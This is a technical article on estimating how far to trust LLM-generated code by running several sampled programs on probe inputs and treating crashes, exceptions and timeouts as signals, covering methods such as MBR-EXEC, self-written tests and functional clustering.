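# Crashes, exceptions and timeouts as signals of uncertainty in LLM code generation

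## Judging generated code without an answer key

Execution-based uncertainty estimation is a family of methods for deciding how far to trust a program written by a large language model (LLM) when there are no correct answers to check it against. The model generates several programs for the same task, a computer runs them all on the same inputs, and a formula turns the differences in their behaviour into a score. If the programs return different values, the model may be uncertain about the task. Some runs return nothing because the program crashes or hangs until the computer stops it. These failures seem to be a bad sign, but it is not obvious how to compare a crash with another program's answer or with another crash.

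Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, believed they were the first to use this kind of uncertainty as a proxy for the correctness of code. They took the technique from research on question answering.

### Sampling, pass@1 and the missing tests

An LLM generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token; at higher settings, it picks less likely tokens more often. The same prompt can therefore produce a different program each time, and the programs sampled for one task are called its candidate programs.

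Whether a model solves a coding problem with a single sample depends partly on luck. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three problems on which one sample from OpenAI's Codex had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of passing the tests. Across the whole benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, and 70.2% when it had 100 samples per problem and only one had to pass.

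The usual metric is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled program passes all the reference tests. If *c* of *n* samples pass, the estimate for that task is *c*/*n*. Some studies record only whether the first program passed. Pass@1 is the simplest case of pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* samples passes, which Chen and colleagues estimate as 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*.

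For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single try and 0.8 with a hundred, because a large batch of near-copies wastes most of its tries. Methods that compare samples also benefit from variety. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, sampled ten programs per task from GPT-4o on short Python exercises. Among the tasks where the model made errors, the samples disagreed on 54% at temperature 0.2 and 81% at temperature 1, so agreement between samples can be partly due to a low temperature.

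Pass@1 needs reference tests, and benchmarks supply them. Four benchmarks carry most of the evidence on failed runs:

- HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each; HumanEval-X repeats them in Java and C++.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) is a crowd-sourced set of entry-level functions, from which studies take different subsets.
- LiveCodeBench consists of competitive-programming problems, and its maintainers keep adding new ones, as *LiveCodeBench* (2024) explains, to limit the chance that a model has met them in training.
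- BigCodeBench has 1,140 harder Python tasks that call on libraries and often allow more than one valid output.

Outside benchmarks, there are usually no tests for generated code. A programmer who uses autocomplete to finish a function has not written unit tests for it, as Chen and colleagues noted of their autocomplete setting. There is also no older, correct version to compare with, because the program is new. Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the general difficulty of automatically determining whether a program's output is correct for a given input. Even where tests exist, they may cover only a small part of the program's behaviour, and some are "flaky", meaning that they can pass and fail on the same code.

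Test inputs are much easier to produce without correct answers attached. Anyone can write ten lists for a sorting function, and software can mutate those into a thousand more. A probe input is an input that every candidate program runs on, without anyone needing to know the correct output.

### Uncertainty, correctness and calibrated probability

People who talk about a "confident" model may mean any of three things.

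A model's uncertainty about a task is high when its candidate programs behave in many different ways and low when they all behave alike. Correctness is a property of a single program, which either does what the task demands or does not. Low uncertainty and correctness often go together, but not always. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) gives a case in which Qwen3-8B wrote three programs for a counting task that agreed perfectly but were all wrong, because each looked only at numbers from 1 to *k*. A model can also be uncertain and still produce a correct program. On the Codex problem with a 0.17 chance of success, about one user in six would have received a working program.

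Probabilities are calibrated when they match long-run frequencies. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, give the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Similarly, a code model is well calibrated if, among all programs to which it assigns a probability *p* of being correct, a fraction *p* are correct.

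Raw confidence figures from LLMs mostly fall short of this. Spiess and colleagues tested thousands of line completions, and only 52% of those with an average token probability above 90% passed. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports that other recent work found the same mismatch, both in token probabilities and in models' ratings of their own code. Estimates can also be too high when agents are asked directly whether they will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), coding agents built on GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini-3-Pro and Opus 4.5 succeeded on 35%, 22% and 27% of their tasks, and all of them overestimated their success.

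One standard way to repair the scores is Platt scaling, which fits a curve from past scores to past successes and uses it to convert each new score into a probability. But this requires knowing which past programs were correct, and that knowledge was scarce to begin with.

An uncertainty score, as used here, is a number that rises as the model seems less sure. It is not a probability, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of a bug. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and adds that calibration, which rescales the score, cannot help if the score barely distinguishes good programs from bad ones.

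Calibration alone is not enough either. Spiess and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, which solves about 72% of MBPP problems. A forecaster who gives every program a 72% chance of being correct is almost perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help a developer decide which program to check first. That decision depends on how well the forecasts rank correct programs above incorrect ones, which AUROC measures.

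AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If two failed tasks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two solved tasks score 0.5 and 0.1, the failure has the higher score in three of the four failure–success pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

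The forecaster with the constant 72% gets 0.5, since every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half.

### Why likeness of text fails for code

The idea of measuring uncertainty by comparing samples came to code from ordinary language, where it had to get past one obstacle. A model that answers "Paris" on one occasion and "It's Paris" on the next has changed its wording and nothing else. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by counting meanings where earlier methods had counted strings. Their method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the Shannon entropy of the groups,

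H = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each group. Entropy is zero when one group holds everything and grows as the probability spreads out.

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three different answers, they have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects that the model is nearly sure. To decide whether to group two answers, Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller language model to test whether each answer logically implies the other in the context of the question.

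Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version of semantic entropy that needs no token probabilities. It uses the share of samples that fall into each group, which suits commercial models whose internals are hidden. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 at spotting wrong answers, against 0.691 for entropy over the raw wording. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method does not help with answers that are consistently wrong.

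Grouping programs by how alike they read can put programs that behave differently in the same group. Ren and colleagues compare FindMax, a function that finds the largest number in a list, with FindMin, which finds the smallest. The two have the same loop and variables, but one uses > where the other uses <. A measure of textual overlap rates them as nearly identical, as does CodeBERT, a neural network that represents code as points in space, with similar code close together. Yet the functions return different results on any list with two different numbers, so they can't both be right. If half of a model's samples were FindMax and half FindMin, a text-based score would indicate low uncertainty.

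It is just as easy to mistake equivalent programs for different ones because their text differs. To find the maximum of a list, one programmer sorts it and takes the last element while another writes a loop, and the two programs share hardly a line. Chen and colleagues found this problem with BLEU, a machine translation score that counts shared word sequences. Wrong programs often scored closer to the reference solution than working ones did.

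The model's own probabilities for whole programs are not a reliable guide to correctness either. Sharma and David asked two models to count the passengers over 60 in a list of coded strings. The three programs from GPT-3.5 were all correct and had log-probabilities of −584.9, −582.3 and −624.1. The three from the older CodeGen model were all wrong, each reading the passenger's "age" from a different part of the phone number, and had log-probabilities of −442.5, −850.4 and −917.7. The program with the highest log-probability, as scored by the model that wrote it, was therefore a wrong one. Log-probabilities are only roughly comparable across models, and longer programs score lower, but a developer looking at the raw figures would have had little else to go on. The programs' behavior does distinguish the two sets, because the three correct programs all do the same thing while the three wrong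 ones each do something different.

Equivalence is stricter for programs than for sentences, because two equivalent programs must behave identically on every possible input. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so Sharma and David check equivalence up to a limited depth by symbolic execution, which traces a program's paths using algebraic symbols in place of actual values. Running the programs on a finite set of probe inputs and comparing their behavior takes less computation. The results can then be used to compute entropy over groups of programs that behave alike (cluster entropy), or the probability that two randomly sampled programs behave differently on a random input (incoherence).

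Cheap it may be, but it only ever shows agreement on the inputs that somebody tried.

### Outcomes and execution signatures

Generated code that no human has read may delete files, open network connections or fill the memory, by accident or because the model learned from malicious examples. Researchers therefore run it in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no access to the rest of the machine. Chen and colleagues built theirs on gVisor, which gives the program an imitation of the host computer's resources, and put a firewall around it. Ren and colleagues start a separate process for each program and disable the commands it could use to shut down the test harness. A sandbox also needs a time limit, because a program stuck in an endless loop would otherwise stall the experiment indefinitely. The limits range from 0.2 to 60 seconds.

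What one program does on one probe input is its outcome. There are three main kinds:

- a returned value, such as 42 or an empty list;
- an exception, the signal that Python and similar languages raise when an operation is impossible, which carries a type. A ValueError means that a function received a value it cannot use, and an IndexError that the program reached for a position beyond the end of a list;
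- a timeout, when the program is still running at the limit.

Uncaught exceptions, timeouts and crashes of the whole process, for instance when memory runs out, are abnormal outcomes. Code with a syntax error is a separate case because it never starts and so has no outcome on any input. Ren and colleagues mark such a program as invalid.

He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, sampled ten programs for a LiveCodeBench task. The programs had to replace every digit in each number with that number's largest digit, so that 523 becomes 555, and add up the results. Eight programs took the largest character of the number as written, while two first converted each character to an integer. Both approaches give the same result on positive numbers. On a negative number, the two programs try to convert the minus sign to an integer,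 and Python raises a ValueError. The other eight run without an error but return an unintended result, such as 55 for −5. The first of the ten programs was one of these eight, and it passed all the reference tests.

The list of a program's outcomes on all the probe inputs, in order, is its execution signature. In symbols, if *o*ₖ(*P*) is the outcome of program *P* on the *k*-th of *N* inputs, the signature is

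σ(*P*) = (*o*₁(*P*), *o*₂(*P*), …, *o*_N(*P*)).

Programs with identical signatures form a behaviour cluster. He et al. normally run ten programs on ten inputs per task, which gives a hundred outcomes. Ren et al. use a hundred programs and up to twenty inputs per task.

### Five programs on four inputs

In a made-up example, a model has written five candidate programs, P1 to P5, for one task. Each has run on the same four probe inputs, and nobody knows the correct outputs.

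| Program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| P2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| P3 | 6 | 3 | ValueError | 2 |
| P4 | 6 | 4 | ValueError | timeout |
| P5 | 6 | 4 | IndexError | timeout |

Input 1 gives no sign that the model was unsure of this task. On input 2, three programs return 3 and two return 4. This disagreement is easy to interpret because no run failed on that input. If the task has one right answer there, at least two of the five programs are wrong.

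The results for input 3 are harder to interpret, because two programs return 0 and three raise an exception. If the input is valid, the exceptions look like bugs. If the task doesn't allow the input, such as an empty list where the description guarantees at least one number, raising an exception may be reasonable, and the disagreement may have little to do with how well the model understood the task. P3 and P4 raise the same type of exception, which may come from the same flaw or be a coincidence. It is also unclear whether a ValueError should count as closer to an IndexError than to 0.

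P4 and P5 both timed out on input 4. Neither produced an output to compare, and one of them might have returned 2 with a longer limit, so it is unclear whether to count the timeouts as agreement. A strict comparison of signatures puts P3 and P5 each in a cluster of its own, even though P3 matches P1 on three of the four inputs and P5 matches it only on input 1.

Which program the user gets also matters. The model and the task are the same for P1 and P5, but one of the other four samples matches P1 on all four inputs and P3 nearly does, while no other sample matches P5 on all four.

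## A failed run as evidence that the program is wrong

In the five-program example, P3 agreed with P1 on three inputs and raised a ValueError on the other. Researchers have treated such crashes in three ways. Some discard the program. Some count the crash as a failed test, which lowers the program's score but does not rule it out. Others treat the crash as a behaviour to compare across samples, including He and colleagues, who label each crash with its error type. The next section covers that comparison.

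Discarding a program that crashes and lowering its score both treat the crash as evidence that the program is wrong, regardless of what the other samples did. This is usually fair when the task allows the input that caused the crash.

### Running queries before they are finished

An early example comes from SQL, the language for querying databases. A system that turns questions into SQL has access to a database, so it can easily run a query to test it, and a query that raises an error can't be correct.

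Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding*, ran queries before the model had finished writing them. Their method builds on beam search, which keeps the *k* most probable partial outputs at each step and extends all of them. Whenever a partial query is complete enough to run, the decoder runs it on the database and drops it from the beam if it raises an error or returns nothing. In one of their examples, the condition "opponent > Haugar" fails because it applies a numerical comparison to text, and "opponent = UEFA" runs but matches no row. The decoder drops both and continues with the remaining conditions.

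Wang and colleagues point out that data scientists often take a non-empty result as a sign that a query is right. But dropping empty results only makes sense if every question has an answer in the table, because it throws out a correct query whenever the true answer is "none".

The check needs no retraining, and Wang and colleagues added it to four existing models. On WikiSQL, a set of about 80,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, the check raised the accuracy of the best model from 78.4% to 83.8%. Most of the gain came from checking individual conditions, since accuracy was 80.2% without that step. Checks on functions such as SUM made almost no difference.

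Execution guidance reduced execution errors from 10.7% of queries to 0.01%, but accuracy rose by only 5.4 points, so about half of the failures became correct queries and the other half became queries that ran but gave a wrong result. Subtracting the errors from the wrong answers shows that 10.9% of the original model's queries ran and gave a wrong result, compared with 16.2% with execution guidance. A user who wants the best available query is better off, but almost none of the remaining mistakes produce an error message.

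Accuracy improved less relative to the drop in errors on ATIS, a set of questions about flights whose queries use six tables on average. There the system could only filter finished queries. Errors fell from 10.5% to 6.3%, and accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.9%.

### Choosing the program that agrees with the others

Filtering removes the programs that fail, but something still has to choose among those that run. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, chose the program whose results agreed most with those of the other samples. They called the method MBR-EXEC, after minimum Bayes risk, a rule from decision theory that picks the option with the smallest expected loss. Nobody knows the correct program, so the samples stand in for what it might be. The method picks the program *p* that minimises

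L(*p*) = Σ ℓ(*p*, *q*),

where the sum runs over all sampled programs *q*. The loss ℓ(*p*, *q*) is 0 if *p* and *q* give the same output on every test input, and 1 if they differ on any of them. No expected outputs are necessary.

Shi and colleagues treat a program that fails to execute on a test input as not equivalent to any other program, even one that also fails. They also count a program as failing if it needs more than 10 seconds or 128 GB of memory. If several programs tie for the lowest loss, the method picks the one to which the model gave the highest probability.

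Suppose a model writes ten programs. On the one test input, six raise the same exception, three return 7 and one returns 8. If matching exceptions counted as agreement, each crashing program would disagree with only four others, and the method would choose a program that crashes. Under the actual rule, a crashing program disagrees with all nine others and has a loss of 9. The programs that return 7 each disagree with seven others and have a loss of 7, so the method chooses one of them. The method can choose a crashing program only if no two programs agree on an output, in which case every program has the maximum loss and the tie-break decides.

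MBR-EXEC keeps the failures in the sum, where each one adds exactly 1 to the loss of every program that ran. The failures therefore don't change which program wins, but they do raise its loss. In the example, the winner disagrees with seven of the nine other samples if the crashes are counted, and with one of three if they aren't. The minimum loss could therefore serve as an uncertainty score that takes failures into account, but Shi and colleagues used it only to choose a program.

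Tests of the method used programs from Codex, with 25 samples per problem and usually a single test input. On Spider, a set of SQL questions, its accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 50.8% for greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step.

MBR-EXEC's gain may come from comparing results, or merely from avoiding programs that don't run. To separate these explanations, Shi and colleagues took selection methods that ignore results, such as choosing the most probable program, and applied them only to candidates that ran without error. This filter improved all of them on both MBPP and Spider. On Spider, choosing the most probable query among those that ran even beat MBR-EXEC at every sample size.

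Another experiment, on MBPP, compared a hard and a soft loss. The hard loss, which is the standard one, treats two programs that differ on one of three inputs the same as two that differ on all three. The soft loss is the fraction of inputs on which they differ. Using more than one input clearly helped, but the soft loss was not significantly better than the hard loss at choosing programs.

Borchmann and Wydmuch (2025), in *Query and Conquer*, applied the approach to newer LLMs and counted partial agreement between queries. They compare the tables that two queries return, column by column, and divide the number of matching cells by the number of cells in the larger table. If two tables have two matching cells and the larger table has five cells, their similarity is 0.4. The method picks the query whose table is most similar to the others on average. It needs no special rule for crashes, because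 failing queries get low similarity scores and aren't picked.

On BIRD, a harder SQL benchmark, this raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B from 44.1% to 54.8% with 30 samples. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 60.6% to 62.1%. Borchmann and Wydmuch looked at which queries had changed and found that most of the improvement came from replacing queries that ran but were wrong, and a smaller part from avoiding crashes.

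Crashes mattered more when the models had to write PipeSQL, a recent dialect that they knew only from instructions in the prompt. Choosing among ten samples typically added around 15 points, and Borchmann and Wydmuch attribute this gain to failing queries, which are more common in an unfamiliar dialect. The value of a crash filter thus depends on how often the model's code crashes.

PipeSQL also made it possible to return to running unfinished queries, because every step of a PipeSQL query is itself a valid query. Choosing the most typical result after each step gave mixed results. One reason is that two equivalent queries can start with different tables and match only after the tables are joined. Accuracy improved when the method rejected a partial query only after it had lost three comparisons. Llama 70B's accuracy was 51.2% when comparing whole queries, 48.7% when choosing strictly at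 each step and 52.0% with the three-loss rule.

### What discarding hides

All these methods aim to deliver a good program. Discarding failed runs is more of a problem when the aim is to measure the model's uncertainty.

In the five-program example, P3, P4 and P5 each fail on at least one input. Filtering them out leaves only P1 and P2, which agree on every input, so the cluster entropy is 0. With all five programs, there are four behaviour clusters, with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.33. The filter removes every program that behaves differently from P1 and P2, so the score no longer reflects that three of the five samples failed.

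The SQL results suggest that it is worth recording whether a query replaced one that failed. Of the WikiSQL queries that ran without execution guidance, about 88% were correct (78.4 out of 89.3). When Wang and colleagues' decoder replaced a failed query, the replacement was correct only about half the time. On ATIS, the figures are 86% and roughly one in five. These are estimates from totals, and they assume that the decoder left the working queries alone. But the gap is large enough that a replacement deserves less trust than a query that ran at the first attempt, even though the two look the same after filtering.

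Some work on uncertainty nevertheless excludes certain failures. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* considers only programs with valid syntax, on the grounds that a compiler can catch the rest. That is a good reason not to predict whether a program with a syntax error is correct, but a weaker reason to ignore such programs when judging other samples for the same task. If four of ten samples don't compile, the other six come from a model that had trouble with the task.

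He et al. offer a better argument for distrusting crashes. They call the share of runs that crash the "CrashPollutionRate" and describe these runs as adding noise. On LiveCodeBench, the rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 27% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Their probe inputs come from a fuzzer, a program that generates inputs by random mutation, and some of those inputs may break the rules of the task. If every candidate program crashes on an input, the crashes are no help in telling the programs apart, and the input may be the cause.

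But this describes only some of the crashes. He and colleagues also report how many inputs at least one program could handle, so the crashes can be roughly divided into two kinds. For Claude Opus 4.5, about two-thirds of the crashed runs were on inputs that crashed every candidate. For the other three models, it was about half. The remaining crashes were on inputs that at least one program handled, so they do distinguish some samples from others. A filter that deletes every failing program discards both kinds of crash.

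### Tests that the model writes for itself

Counting a crash as a failed test includes it in the score, but tests need expected outputs. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) describes a method in which the model supplies those outputs.

For each task, the model writes one program by greedy decoding. It then writes ten tests at temperature 0.8 from a separate prompt, with instructions to cover a mix of normal, edge and boundary cases and not to implement the function. Each test is normally a Python assertion that the function returns a particular value for particular arguments. A sandbox runs the program on every test with a four-second limit. Compile errors, exceptions, timeouts and values that differ from the expected one all count as failures.

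If *P*ⱼ is 1 when the program passes test *j* and 0 when it fails, the score for *M* tests is

U_func = 1 − (1/*M*) Σ *P*ⱼ.

A program that passes seven of ten tests scores 0.3. One with a syntax error fails all ten and scores 1.

The score measures how far a single program and the tests written by the same model contradict each other, not how far candidate programs disagree. Earlier systems such as CodeT used such tests to choose between programs. *Code Is More Than Text* uses them to judge how far to trust a program the model has already produced.

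*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* calls the tests that a model writes for its own code inherently unreliable as a standard of correctness, because they aren't guaranteed to match the task. A model that misunderstands the task may well repeat the mistake in its tests, so that a wrong program passes all of them. However, tests with some mistakes can still be useful as a score, as long as incorrect programs fail them more often than correct ones do.

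In the experiments, self-written tests alone distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 averaged over all models and benchmarks. The experiments covered five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and four sets of Python problems: HumanEval, MBPP, and the introductory and interview-level problems of APPS, a collection from competitive-programming sites. Hidden official tests determined which programs were correct. Ten self-written tests worked better than fewer, but not as well as the official tests would have.

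Signals that don't involve running the code do worse. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested 17 of them, including token probabilities, the textual similarity of samples and the verdicts of LLM judges, on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best signal for each combination of model and benchmark had an AUROC of only 0.598 to 0.696, and the best signal varied between combinations. These figures are not directly comparable with those in *Code Is More Than Text*, because the models and test suites differ. In one example, the task was to compare every pair of elements in a list. A program that only compared neighbours got about the same average token confidence as a correct one, though a single well-chosen test would expose the bug.

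### Adding token entropy and plans

*Code Is More Than Text* combines the tests with two other signals:

- The lexical signal is the average entropy of the five tokens about which the model was least certain. The reasoning is that one wrong operator can break a program, and an average over all tokens would drown it out.
- The algorithmic signal compares ten plans. The model describes its solution in 6 to 10 numbered steps of ordinary language, without code, and a measure of word overlap determines how similar the plans are. The less similar they are, the higher the score.

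The three scores have different scales, so the method converts each one to a rank. It orders all tasks in the evaluation set by that score and rescales their positions to run from 0 to 1. The combined score is

U_ens = 0.2 *r*_lex + 0.4 *r*_func + 0.4 *r*_algo,

where each *r* is a rank. A task at 0.9 for token entropy, 0.5 for tests and 0.7 for plans gets 0.18 + 0.20 + 0.28 = 0.66.

Ranks make the scores simple to combine, but each score then depends on the rest of the batch. The same program would get a different score among harder tasks, and a developer with a single task would need to keep a reference set of earlier tasks to rank it against. With ten tests, the test score can also take only eleven values, so many tasks share a rank.

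The weights came from a grid search that tried combinations in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the highest AUROC. *Code Is More Than Text* reports that the search used a small validation set from "the training data" and not the evaluation benchmarks. This is the right precaution, but the paper doesn't specify which training data, and HumanEval has no training set. The paper also reports that many other weights work about as well, but it doesn't give the figures.

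The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.776 across the five models, against 0.696 for the strongest baseline from work on natural language. The 0.696 figure favors the baselines because it uses the best one for each model. One baseline groups programs by symbolic execution, but none runs several candidate programs on shared inputs and compares the outcomes. The experiments therefore don't show whether self-written tests are better than checking whether samples agree on probe inputs.

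Most of the improvement over the baselines comes from the tests, which reach 0.752 alone. The combination isn't always best, contrary to the claim in the paper's appendix that it is best or tied for best throughout. On introductory APPS problems, Qwen3-14B's token entropy alone scored 0.813 and the combination 0.792. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on HumanEval, the tests alone scored 0.861 and the combination 0.842.

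To show that the signals complement each other, *Code Is More Than Text* reports their correlations for one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on MBPP. They are low, between 0.10 and 0.22. But low correlation only means that the signals are different. A column of random numbers would also correlate with nothing. It takes an ablation to find out whether each signal helps:

| Signals in the score | AUROC on MBPP |
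|---|---|
| Tests, plans and token entropy | 0.748 |
| Without token entropy | 0.746 |
| Without plans | 0.739 |
| Without tests | 0.617 |

Removing the tests lowers AUROC by 0.131, while removing the plans lowers it by 0.009 and removing token entropy by 0.002, so the combined score depends mostly on the tests on this benchmark. The other signals add more on interview-level APPS problems, where the same model's tests alone had an AUROC of 0.738 and the combination reached 0.800.

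The tests are also cheap. On HumanEval with Qwen3-14B, they took about 3.1 seconds per problem, compared with 6.6 seconds for the plans.

### Crash, wrong answer or wrong test

A program can fail a self-written test because it crashes or hangs, because it returns a wrong value, or because the test is wrong. The formula adds all of these together.

The five programs from the example show how this affects the score. Suppose the model writes one test for each of the four inputs, and the correct outputs are 6, 3, 0 and 2. The middle column gives the scores if all four tests are right. The last column gives the scores if the model makes one mistake and expects 4 on input 2.

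| Program | Score with correct tests | Score with one wrong test |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| P2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| P3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| P4 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| P5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With correct tests, P4 scores 0.75 because of one wrong value, one exception and one timeout, but the score doesn't distinguish between these kinds of failure. With the wrong test, P1 scores 0.25 although it is correct on every input, the same score P3 got with correct tests for a real crash. The wrong test also makes P3, P4 and P5 tie at 0.5, even though P3 fails on one input and the other two fail on three inputs each.

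The same loss of detail occurs in *UCoder* (2025), a method for unsupervised code generation. It groups programs by their test results, recording only a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a failure. Its premise is that correct programs behave alike while incorrect ones fail in many different ways. Yet it puts two programs that fail the same tests in the same group, even if one crashes and the other returns a wrong number, so the record omits much of that variety.

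Crashes are worth separating from failed assertions. When a model writes an assertion, it can get either the input or the expected value wrong. A wrong expected value makes a correct program fail the test, but it can't make the program crash. An exception is therefore evidence that doesn't depend on the model having worked out the right answer, which is often the hardest part of writing a test.

Whether a failed run is evidence that the program is wrong still depends on the input. If the model calls the function with too few arguments, Python raises a TypeError even if the program is correct. An assertion that a function returns a certain value also can't express that the function should raise an exception, so a program that correctly raises one for negative numbers will fail any such assertion that uses a negative input.

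*Code Is More Than Text* does not report how many of the failures were crashes, timeouts, wrong values or faulty tests. The 13.1 points on MBPP reflect all of these together, and crashes could account for most of them or almost none. To find out, researchers could compute the score twice from the same runs, once counting only exceptions and timeouts as failures and once counting only wrong values, and compare the two AUROCs.

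## A failed run as one more behaviour to compare

A failed run can raise an uncertainty score without anyone deciding whether the program should have failed. The execution signature records the exception as the outcome for that input, and the score depends on whether the other samples have the same outcome. If ten candidate programs all raise a ValueError on an empty list, their outcomes match, and the model's uncertainty about how to handle empty lists seems low. If five raise a ValueError and five return 0, the outcomes differ, just as they would if five returned 1 and five returned 0.

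Cluster entropy, the share of the largest cluster and incoherence all measure agreement between outcomes, so each needs a rule for when two outcomes are the same. The rule is usually obvious for returned values but not for failures, and some of the papers don't state theirs.

### Cluster entropy and the largest share

In the five-program example, the behaviour clusters have sizes 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the cluster entropy is

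H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.33 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The maximum for five programs is ln 5 ≈ 1.61, which they reach when no two behave alike, so 1.33 is a high score.

A simpler measure is the largest cluster's share of the programs, which here is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. A low share means high uncertainty. The two measures can rank tasks differently because only entropy depends on how the programs outside the largest cluster are divided. Suppose that for one task, ten programs split into two clusters of five, and for another, five programs agree while the other five each do something different. The largest share is 0.5 for both, but the entropy is 0.69 for the even split and 1.50 for the scattered one.

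Both measures require a perfect match, so a single crash is enough to put a program in another cluster. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* that the fraction of matching outcomes has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than a yes-or-no test of whether all outcomes match. This is one argument for the graded distances in the next section.

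### Functional clustering

The largest cluster was first a way to choose a program. MBR-EXEC's hard loss, for example, favours the largest group of programs that run and agree. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, also use the size of the cluster to decide whether to answer at all. Their method has four steps:

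1. A model writes *n* candidate programs for the task.
2. A model writes *m* probe inputs, without expected outputs. The prompt asks for valid inputs that include edge cases.
3. A sandbox runs every program on every input, and programs with identical results go into the same cluster.
4. If the largest cluster holds at least a share τ of the programs, the method returns any program from it. Otherwise it abstains.

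As in UCoder, the premise is that correct programs behave alike and mistakes scatter, so a large cluster is evidence of correctness.

The published algorithm stores whatever the sandbox returns and compares the results for exact equality. The paper doesn't specify what the sandbox returns after an exception or a timeout, so it is unclear how the method treats failed runs. This could change which program the method returns. Suppose that 40 of 100 programs crash on every input because they all lack a necessary library import, 35 are correct, and the other 25 all behave differently. If the sandbox stores the same marker for every failure, the crashing programs form the largest cluster, and the method returns one of them with a confidence of 0.4. If a failed run matches nothing, as in MBR-EXEC, the method returns a correct program with a confidence of 0.35.

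Programs can also agree because they print nothing. On LiveCodeBench, a program has to print its answer, but some samples never called their main function or left out the final print statement. These programs don't crash, but they all produce the same empty output on every input.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe tested the method on HumanEval with samples from GPT-4o, and on LiveCodeBench with 100 programs per task, half from GPT-4o and half from Claude 3 Haiku. On LiveCodeBench, the method cut the error rate from about 65% to 2%, mostly by giving no answer to tasks that would otherwise have received a wrong one. The share of correct answers rose only slightly, from 35.1% with single samples to 36.8% with the method.

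These figures leave out seven tasks that allow more than one correct output. When those tasks are included, the method solved 31.1% of tasks at the same error limit, slightly less than the 34.0% for a single sample. Error rates for individual models were also higher than 2%. When the threshold for GPT-4o was set so that the method solved as many tasks as the model normally would, it answered 36.9% of tasks correctly and 4.1% incorrectly, so about one in ten of the answers it returned was wrong.

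A stricter threshold produced no errors, but the method then answered only 33 of the 212 tasks (15.6%). With so few answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also tuned the threshold on the same tasks, so the error rate on new tasks could be even higher.

They examined the tasks for which the largest cluster was wrong and sorted them by cause. Removing these tasks one category at a time takes the set from 219 to 107:

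| Cause | Tasks removed |
|---|---|
| More than one valid output | 7 |
| Program ignores a constraint in the task | 14 |
| Wrong algorithm | 17 |
| Incomplete program or one-line slip | 22 |
| Valid approach, but too slow for the reference tests | 52 |

Nearly half of the 112 tasks are included because the programs were too slow. The programs in each cluster gave the same outputs on the probe inputs but timed out on the official tests. A score can register a timeout only if some probe input is large enough to cause one. In the 22 tasks with slips or incomplete programs, those mistakes were in the largest cluster, which is a problem for the premise that careless mistakes differ from program to program.

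### What the "exponential guarantees" cover

The paper's abstract promises "exponential guarantees", which come from a standard result in probability, the Chernoff bound. Let *C* be the share of all the programs the model might write for a task that behave like the chosen one, and let Ĉ be that share among the *n* samples. If *C* is below the threshold τ, then

Pr[Ĉ ≥ τ] ≤ exp(−*n* D(τ ‖ *C*)),

where D(τ ‖ *C*) = τ ln(τ/*C*) + (1−τ) ln((1−τ)/(1−*C*)) measures how far apart the two shares are. The probability of wrongly accepting a cluster as large enough thus shrinks exponentially with the number of samples.

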